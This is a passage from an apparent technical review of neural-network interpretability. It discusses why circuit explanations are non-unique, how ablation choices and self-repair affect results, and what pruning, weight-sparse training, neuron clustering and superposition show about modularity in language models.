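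Harder tasks seem to reduce the number of explanations. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Even the sparsest explanation was not unique. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

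An analyst can sometimes design an intervention to distinguish between two rival algorithms. Suppose one algorithm for XOR assigns a unit the value x1 OR x2, and another assigns it x1 AND NOT x2. With base 0,0 and source 0,1, the inserted value is 1 under the first algorithm and the output should rise to 1. Under the second, the inserted value is 0 and the output should not change. But if the algorithms assign their values to different units, the network may compute both sets of values, and both algorithms can pass. There may then be no single answer to which algorithm the network uses.

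*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a partial remedy for a related case, in which a network has two parallel pathways and either is sufficient for its behaviour. A circuit with either pathway alone can reproduce that behaviour. In this case, the explanation becomes unique if it must also predict the effects of interventions on single components.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, instead ask which claims about a network a finite number of interventions can settle. Let D be the average information that one intervention gives for distinguishing the network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. Establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α then takes, on average, at least

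log(1/α) / D

interventions. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, for example, that is about 300. If a network for which the claim is false would give exactly the same results, D is zero and no number of trials is enough.

They also measured how much equally accurate networks differ. Thirty recurrent networks learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also looked for attention heads that carried the answer to the Mary-and-John task in five language models with GPT-2's architecture, each trained from a different random seed. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was sufficient, while GPT-2 itself needed three heads. A small circuit can therefore be unique within a network and still differ between networks.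 Its size also depends on how reliably the intervention must work. At a threshold of 95%, the five models needed two or three heads.

The circuit found also varies with the choice of examples and settings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven analytic choices, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that they were not just different views of the same computation.

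### Parts examined in isolation

Rival explanations also arise when an analyst looks closely at one part of a network. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "[()]", in which every bracket must close in the right order. The natural algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets and closes the most recent one first. An analyst might therefore expect the attention in the second layer to point to the last bracket still open.

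The transformers predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not have this pattern. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two attention patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the network received position information, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore seems to depend on what the first layer provides, and an analyst looking only at the second layer would miss this dependence.

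They also proved that a transformer can solve the task while attending equally to every earlier position. Under their assumptions, the key condition is that the two brackets of a matched pair cancel each other's effect on later predictions. A further theorem shows that, given any one weight matrix in a sufficiently large random transformer, the transformer can very likely be pruned to approximate either of two different functions while that matrix ends up the same in both, so the matrix alone can't identify the function.

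These results apply to methods that inspect parts separately, including any attempt to name a module from its weights alone, but not to tests of a part's role in the whole network. The trained transformers also did much worse on strings about sixteen times longer than those in training, so there may have been no general bracket-matching rule in them to find.

### Results that depend on the ablation method

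The result of a causal test also depends on which activations are replaced and what they are replaced with. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined GPT-2's circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The circuit's discoverers had replaced everything outside it with average activations and reported that 87% of the model's preference for the correct name survived. But they had replaced the outputs of whole heads, although their hypothesis was about particular connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections, the median score was well over 100%. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the scores.

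The circuit's score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model scores the correct name 4 points above the incorrect one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 2 and 3 points. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 300%) / 2 = 175%. A good average can also hide large errors on individual prompts, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

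Some of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. Setting a part to zero removes everything it supplies, including constant signals, whereas replacing its activations with those from another input removes only what varies between the inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons had similar effects on new questions. Yet replacing their activations with those from other questions made almost no difference, because the activations hardly varied. Like h3, these neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the network depended on, and there was no evidence that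 they carried information about any particular capital.

### Self-repair

When part of a network is damaged, other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another to make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the duplication that dropout encourages can't be the whole explanation.

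Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. A head contributes directly to the score of the correct next word. Self-repair is the change in that score when the head's output is replaced, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output removes that contribution, but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

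Self-repair can occur without a spare copy of the function. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activity by its overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a different mechanism in GPT-2. After three heads that copy the correct name were removed, two heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39% of the self-repair, apparently because they had less to suppress.

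Yavuz also found evidence of more direct redundancy in three language models, which he tested on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires the model to identify Simba before answering "Scar". Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first-step question usually shifted the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. But part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

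If pruning deletes a module's backup, overwriting that module may have the predicted effect in the pruned network but little effect in the dense one.

### Formal tests and known answers

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about a circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the examples and worse on the other half.
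- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights (*Tracr*, 2023), and both passed all three tests. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task and one for choosing a later year, both in GPT-2, failed all three. About half of the connections in the year circuit were unnecessary.

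Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than most random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, so they were not arbitrary. A bad circuit could pass the equivalence and independence tests if there are too few examples, because passing only requires that the data show no significant difference or relationship. None of the tests checks what the circuit computes, so an analyst could find a circuit that passes all three and still misread its algorithm.

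Researchers can test these methods on networks whose algorithms are known, but the correct circuit can still depend on how they intervene on the connections. For example, one Tracr network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input, so replacing its signal with that from another input has no effect. Zeroing the connection, however, breaks the network. Miller and colleagues tested three automatic search methods that used replacement. The methods seemed to make mistakes when scored against the connections needed under zeroing, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when scored against those needed under replacement.

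Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from the transformer weights they had been compiled into. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Evidently, many of its programs computed the right function without matching the original, though some of the differences may be trivial.

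Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. They built on the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which performs interchange interventions during training and penalises a network when its output differs from the algorithm's prediction. With this method alone, parts outside the intended circuit can still affect the output, so they added a penalty for that.

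Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of these networks and one with a simplified Mary-and-John circuit. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that matter little, clearly outperformed a method that learns a mask over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient, did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points (integrated gradients) was a strong competitor to ACDC. None of the five methods clusters units, and the known circuits specify attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, not groups of units within a block. The benchmark therefore can't yet show whether clustering finds the right units.

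### Testing a module found by pruning

Repeating the analysis with different random seeds shows whether a module is typical, but analysts must first match modules across networks. Unit numbers are arbitrary, because exchanging two hidden units along with all their weights leaves a network's function unchanged. Analysts can instead match modules by function, by recording how interchange interventions on each module change the output and pairing modules with the same record. On the four-input task, each record would have 256 entries, and the records would distinguish the two AND gates.

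Pruning doesn't reorder the units, which makes it easier to transfer a finding back to the dense network. The analyst can overwrite the same units there and check the same predictions. If the predictions fail, other units may contain a copy of the computation, so the analyst then also overwrites units with similar responses. The finding transfers only if overwriting the original units or one of these larger groups has the predicted effect.

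The table lists results that would count against a module. A weaker result may only remove the evidence for it, for example if shuffled networks cluster as well as trained ones, or if masks work as well on random networks.

| Possible artefact | Test | Result that would refute the module |
|---|---|---|
| Chance grouping | Repeat the interchange interventions on random groups with the same size, layer and typical activity | Random groups fit the predictions equally well |
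| Structure made by retraining | Overwrite the same units, and then any likely copies, in the dense network | The predictions hold in the pruned network, but no such group satisfies them in the dense one |
| Function made by the mask | Turn the mask off and overwrite only the signals carried by the selected weights | The output changes when the sub-function's value does not, or fails to change when it should |
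| Constant signal | Compare setting the group to zero with giving it values from other inputs | Only setting it to zero has an effect |
| Redundancy | Overwrite the suspected copies separately and together, inserting both 0s and 1s | The predictions fail even when all the copies change together; if they hold only then, the module is larger than claimed |
| Equally good rival | Choose base and source inputs for which the two algorithms predict different outputs | The output follows the rival |
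| Accident of one training run | Train and prune networks from several seeds, then match their modules by function | Most networks have no matching module, which refutes a claim about the task but not about the original network |

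## Pruning and clustering in language models

In most of the small networks discussed so far, each layer sends its results only to the next one, through weights that stay the same for every input. A graph of the weights therefore shows which units can affect which. This is not true of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers known as the residual stream. Every component reads this list, computes something, and adds its result to the list. If y₀ is the token's initial representation and yⱼ is the output of component j, then component i computes

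yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

so it can use the output of every earlier component. Some components are feedforward layers, which process each token separately and contain ordinary units, or neurons. Others are attention heads, which also read the lists of earlier tokens. A head's weights are fixed, but the tokens it reads from depend on the input. The same head may connect the end of one sentence to "Mary" and the end of another to "John".

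The strength of one component's direct effect on another depends on how well the pattern it writes matches the pattern the other reads. Suppose the residual stream has only two channels and a neuron writes (1, 1) to them. A later neuron with weights (1, 0) receives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, while one with weights (1, −1) receives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A graph of the raw weights would link the first neuron to both later neurons, although it directly affects only one.

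Researchers call these combined connections virtual weights. In a transformer without normalisation layers, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, changes none of the virtual weights or outputs. It would change all the raw weights, however, so clustering them could give groups that depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Virtual weights avoid this problem, but their sizes can still mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates them for a one-layer transformer, after replacing its neurons with learned features. The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. Among those connecting the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The study attributes such connections to superposition, since the residual stream has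 too few channels to keep everything separate.

Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size, which is a problem for methods that group units by weight size. Measuring each weight's effect on the output was more informative, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. But the model still had more helpful virtual weights than it originally had parameters, so even an accurate graph of this tiny model would be far too large to read.

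### Removing connections between components

Most researchers therefore prune a language model for one task at a time. They look for a circuit for that task, usually made up of attention heads, whole feedforward layers and the connections between them.

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with ACDC. ACDC tests each connection separately, so it is too slow for large models and can misjudge connections whose effects depend on one another. Edge attribution patching is much faster, but its gradient-based estimates are often poor.

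In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar and colleagues instead learn a mask over all the connections at once, with the model's weights frozen. The sum that component i reads becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where zⱼᵢ is the mask value for the connection from j to i, and ỹⱼ is the output of component j on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with different names. Removing a connection therefore replaces its signal with one from another input, as in an interchange intervention. During training, the mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the method rounds them at the end. It has to store every earlier output separately, because each component now reads its own mixture of them.

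The training objective is to match the full model's output distribution with few connections. High sparsity was hard to reach with masks on connections alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each component that can remove all its outgoing connections together.

They compared the three methods on the smallest GPT-2 model, using a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates. The table gives results for circuits with about 3.4% of the model's connections. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is 0 when they are identical. Choosing between the two names at random would give an error of 0.69.

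| Method | Error, 200 examples | Time | Error, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The methods differed much less in quality on a single-template version of the task and on a task about gendered pronouns. How they compare therefore depends on how varied the examples are.

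Edge pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million connections between components. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave three worked examples. The instruction circuit had 1,041 connections and an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The example circuit had 1,464 connections and an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

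The circuits behave less like the full model than these small gaps in accuracy suggest. They apparently gave the same answer as the model on only 90% and 91.25% of the expressions, so they failed on some expressions that the model got right, and vice versa.

The two circuits shared 653 connections, about 1,700 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses shared mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. But random circuits are a weak baseline, because both CodeLlama circuits have to read Boolean expressions and answer "True" or "False". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit: its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers cannot separate shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. Better evidence is that each CodeLlama circuit did fairly well on the other's prompts,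 and that the 653 shared connections alone reached accuracies of 72.5% and 68.25%.

A thousand connections is a tiny fraction of the model, but still a lot to interpret by hand. Each connection also joins whole heads or feedforward layers, so the circuit shows where information travels but not how the components transform it.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits understandable down to individual neurons and weights. At OpenAI, they trained transformers that had few connections from early in training, rather than pruning a finished dense model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

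They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on which mark opened it. For each task, they froze the weights and learned a mask over the nodes. The nodes were neurons, attention channels, and points where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. They fixed the removed nodes at their average activations and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

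Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's response to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The algorithm is compositional in the sense used here because the head combines two separate sub-functions, finding the mark and identifying its type.

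Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the unpruned model. They also made that model add an extra bracket to a flat list by placing an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment.

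These are strong tests because the predicted mistakes are unusual and the inputs weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although that alone doesn't show that they use the same algorithm.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike in the dense models it examined.

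The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect this kind of model ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

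### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps, called bridges, between their activations at each layer. Part of the training objective was for a computation to start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

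They then changed one channel in a sparse circuit and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Switching a channel that represented the type of quotation mark from double to single greatly raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. Changing a channel that distinguished "while True" from "return True" had a weaker effect, also in the expected direction.

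These results show that a bridge can find information that affects the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model calculates or uses this information in the same steps as the sparse circuit. To test that, an analyst could change several intermediate values in the sparse circuit, one at a time, and check whether the corresponding changes in the dense model have the same effects on its later activations and output. The bridge experiments covered only two tasks in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

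### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The search for a small circuit can create a computation that was not in the model, even when the model is sparse. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and repeated the main comparison. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, but on one of the three tasks only two of them did.

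Drori then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to extract. But the nonsense result means that finding a small, accurate circuit does not prove that the model performs the task.

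Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to all tokens, although it focused on the name in the full model. The circuit did not need this focus because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node responded negatively to female names, whereas it responded positively to male names in the full model.

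The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun referred to the person named first. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must largely have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs failed almost completely on same-gender sentences, which suggests that they used only the second name.

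Layer normalisation, which accounts for some self-repair, can also give a circuit an ability that its nodes did not have in the full model. After heavy pruning, it amplifies the little activity that remains, so a node that contributed only a little to the right answer in the full model can determine the answer in the circuit. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

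Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but on the pronoun task it led to circuits of around 100 nodes. The results therefore cast most doubt on circuit size as a measure of understanding, and less on the bracket circuit, because that circuit correctly predicted the unpruned model's behaviour.

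### Grouping neurons into experts

Clustering methods for transformers have mostly focused on the neurons in feedforward layers. In mixture-of-experts language models, each feedforward layer consists of several groups of neurons, called experts, and only a few experts are active for a given token. Researchers have also divided the feedforward layers of ordinary models into experts after training, originally to save computation. This procedure is called MoEfication.

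*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) used such divisions to test whether neurons with similar functions are grouped together. It reports that neurons specialised in a function were concentrated in particular experts, and that perturbing those experts significantly affected the function. The division into experts stabilised early in training, before the functions of individual neurons did. The perturbation results are better evidence than activity alone, but like the ablations of image classifiers, they don't show what an expert computes.

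*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) grouped neurons by their incoming weights. Neuron activity had looked random, but the grouping revealed clear blocks of frequently active neurons. The study then compared how these groups, called experts, were used across eight language tasks. Expert 33 was active in all of them, while expert 19 was heavily used in only some.

Expert 19 is hard to interpret as a module for a particular function because it was very active on QQP and MNLI but barely active on MRPC and RTE. The task in both QQP and MRPC is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in both MNLI and RTE it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The expert's activity therefore differed between datasets that require the same judgement, and may have depended on their topics or style instead. Blocks of activity are also a weak result by themselves,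 since neurons with similar incoming weights receive similar signals and should tend to be active together whatever they contribute to the output.

### Communities of neurons across layers

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups of neurons that can span many layers. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, and about 10 million short texts. For each text, they estimated every feedforward neuron's effect on the predicted next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient, which is essentially the score Neural Sculpting uses to prune units. They then selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

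Their graph connects neurons that appear together in these lists unusually often, and it ignores the weights between them. For example, if two neurons were each listed for 1% of 10 million texts, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. To connect two neurons, the researchers required a count at least 8 standard deviations above the expected value, or about 1,250 in this example. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities, running it at six levels of detail and keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

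They tested each community on new texts in three ways, always within a chosen set of layers:

- Setting the community's neurons to zero had to change the prediction substantially.
- Keeping the community and setting almost all the other feedforward neurons in those layers to zero had to leave the prediction nearly the same.
- Setting almost all the feedforward neurons in those layers to zero, including the community, had to change it substantially.

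The last test rules out layers that hardly matter for the text. In the second and third tests, a few neurons stayed on because they were important for more than 20% of texts.

One community of six neurons in six layers helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Setting these neurons to zero changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, changed it by 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons changed it by 3.15, less than removing just the six did, presumably because the other neurons push the model towards words that don't fit after "an".

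Communities passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the texts. The figure fell to 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. A community explains only what its layers contribute, because attention and the feedforward neurons in all other layers were still working normally. The 10.3% is therefore not the share of the model's predictions that the researchers explained.

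As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues randomly exchanged neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the size of each community and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller experiment, the shuffled communities passed for 2.9% of texts and the real ones for 9.9%. Shuffling is a better control than the random groups used for image classifiers, because it keeps neurons that are often important. Some communities can still pass by chance, which is unsurprising given the number of communities and sets of layers tested.

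The community for "an" looks more like a collection of partial copies than a sequence of steps. Removing any one of its six neurons made almost no difference, and one neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the community's effect alone. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

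A language model categorized the function of each community found at one level of detail. Of these communities, 42.3% involved common phrases such as "each other", 19.5% suppressed particular words, and only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation, including arithmetic. The method may miss many retrieval and computation communities because it examines only the last token of each text, so it cannot find neurons that prepare intermediate results at earlier tokens. It finds reusable functions without anyone naming them in advance, but it has not yet shown how several communities combine to carry out a longer computation.

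Edge pruning has been used on a larger model, CodeLlama-13B, than any other method covered here. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 study of individual neurons and their circuits in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters.

### Combining circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for composition more directly. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten string operations, such as copying, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols. They then froze the model and, for each operation, learned a mask over its activations, replacing the removed activations with averages.

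Each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well on its own operation. The circuits for repeating a string, swapping its ends and echoing its last symbol could also copy strings, but the copying circuit could not perform the other operations. The copying circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. One would expect this if copying were a shared sub-function, although repeating a string also requires the model to determine when to start again.

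For most pairs of circuits, 20% to 30% of the activations in at least one circuit were in both. This overlap may be little more than chance. The largest circuit kept 39% of the model's activations, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 24%. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more. About 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair was also in the larger one, compared with at most 39% for random circuits. Despite this overlap, the three circuits did relatively badly on one another's tasks.

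Even this comparison may overstate the similarity, because some parts of the model are useful for almost everything. The copying circuit kept most of the attention from the model's output side to its input but almost none of the output side's feedforward neurons. If other circuits do the same, they will overlap a lot even if the neurons they keep within each part are unrelated. Shuffling the selected activations within each layer and type of component would control for this.

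Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could echo, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union of the swapping and reversing circuits shifted strings correctly 33% of the time. Combining circuits could also reduce accuracy. The reversing circuit was up to 96% accurate at reversing, but its union with the swapping circuit was only 45% accurate.

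The researchers see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. But a union of circuits does not run one operation after another. Repeating A B C produces A B C A B C and reversing it produces C B A, while echoing it should produce A B C C, which no sequence of repeating and reversing can give. The full model could already echo, and the input specified that operation, so the union may have worked only because it restored enough of the model. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeating circuit would test this explanation.

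A more direct test of composition would use a nested command, such as reversing the result of a swap. The analyst would look for the swapped string inside the model, replace it with one from another input, and check whether the model reverses the replacement.

### Reuse across tasks

Transformers can reuse components more easily than the feedforward networks that learned addition separately for each pair of inputs, because they apply the same weights at every token and attention can bring different information to those weights. However, a shared component may not do the same job each time.

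Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. They also intervened on the model and found evidence that the tasks share steps. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and ARC science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. Some heads and layers may therefore appear in many circuits because nearly every task depends on them, not because the tasks share an algorithm.

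Addition is a more convincing case of neurons being reused. Shilov and colleagues describe earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help add numbers in plain sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. The reference lists for each kind of question ranged from 28 neurons for plain sums to 15 for weekdays, so not all of the neurons seem to matter equally for every kind.

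A component can also keep the same role when only the wording of a task changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied attention heads whose outputs represent the task in words. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs for both. Unrelated tasks often used different heads. These matching outputs are stronger evidence of reuse than overlap alone, though later parts of the model could still use the same output in different ways. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separately examines which facts a shared component responds to and how its output affects later components when the task changes but the facts don't.

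If reusing circuits matters, it should also help predict when a model will succeed. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests this by locating a reference circuit independently and using it to predict performance on individual arithmetic problems in other formats, such as words instead of digits. A successful prediction would be evidence that the overlap isn't a coincidence, but showing that the model succeeds because of the shared circuit would still require intervening on that circuit.

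## When single units are the wrong parts

Clustering puts each unit in one group, so it can separate two functions only if they use different units. Under superposition, this condition fails because some units represent several features (properties of the input, such as the presence of an open bracket). The computation may still consist of separate parts, but no grouping of the units will isolate them.

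### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to pass three features through two hidden units and reproduce them at three outputs. Each feature is a number from 0 to 1 and is usually 0. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two units, with equal angles between the directions:

h1 = x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.5x3

h2 = 0.87x2 − 0.87x3

The outputs read the hidden units along the same three directions:

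y1 = ReLU(h1)

y2 = ReLU(−0.5h1 + 0.87h2)

y3 = ReLU(−0.5h1 − 0.87h2)

If x2 is 1 and the others are 0, then h1 is −0.5 and h2 is 0.87. This makes y2 equal to 1, apart from rounding, and the sums for y1 and y3 are negative, so ReLU sets both to 0. The network does equally well when only x1 or only x3 is active. It makes mistakes only when features are active at the same time. For example, if x1 and x2 are both 1, y1 and y2 are 0.5 instead of 1.

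If three features are each on in 1% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are on together in about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is on half the time, as in a full truth table, two or more are on together in half of all inputs. Superposition is therefore a more serious problem for studying language models, where most features are absent from most texts, than for studying small Boolean networks.

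Grouping the two hidden units together doesn't separate any of the features, and treating each unit as its own part doesn't match the features either. Removing h1 destroys x1 and weakens x2 and x3. Removing h2 leaves x1 intact but makes x2 and x3 indistinguishable, because each then produces 0.25 at both y2 and y3.

The weights, however, divide cleanly into three sets, one for each feature. Deleting the weights for x2 changes nothing when only x1 or x3 is on, so each set is a functional module. A mask over individual weights could find these sets, but only because each feature has its own input unit. Deeper in a network, a feature is often a pattern across many units, so a single weight can also serve several features.

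Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one version, some neurons responded to a single feature and others to several. Single layers of real networks can also contain this mixture. The researchers expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the tidy geometry of their toy models would.

The amount of superposition can vary. In toy models with 10,240 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that networks with strong superposition represented every feature, while those with weak superposition represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if the features in such a model use up all of its capacity, they fall into groups that each occupy a separate subspace. Clustering directions instead of units might then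 separate these groups, but not features within the same group, such as the three described above.

### Changing the axes

Even without superposition, the units may be the wrong axes. Take a network that copies x1 and x2 through two hidden units without ReLU, so that h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. It consists of two unconnected chains, and its n-cut is 0. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives

h1 = 0.71(x1 + x2)

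h2 = 0.71(x2 − x1)

y1 = 0.71(h1 − h2)

y2 = 0.71(h1 + h2)

The outputs are the same as before, but every unit now connects to every unit in the next layer. The network had been perfectly clusterable, but now its best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1, with half of the edge weight crossing between them. This is the score we would expect if the edges had nothing to do with the groups.

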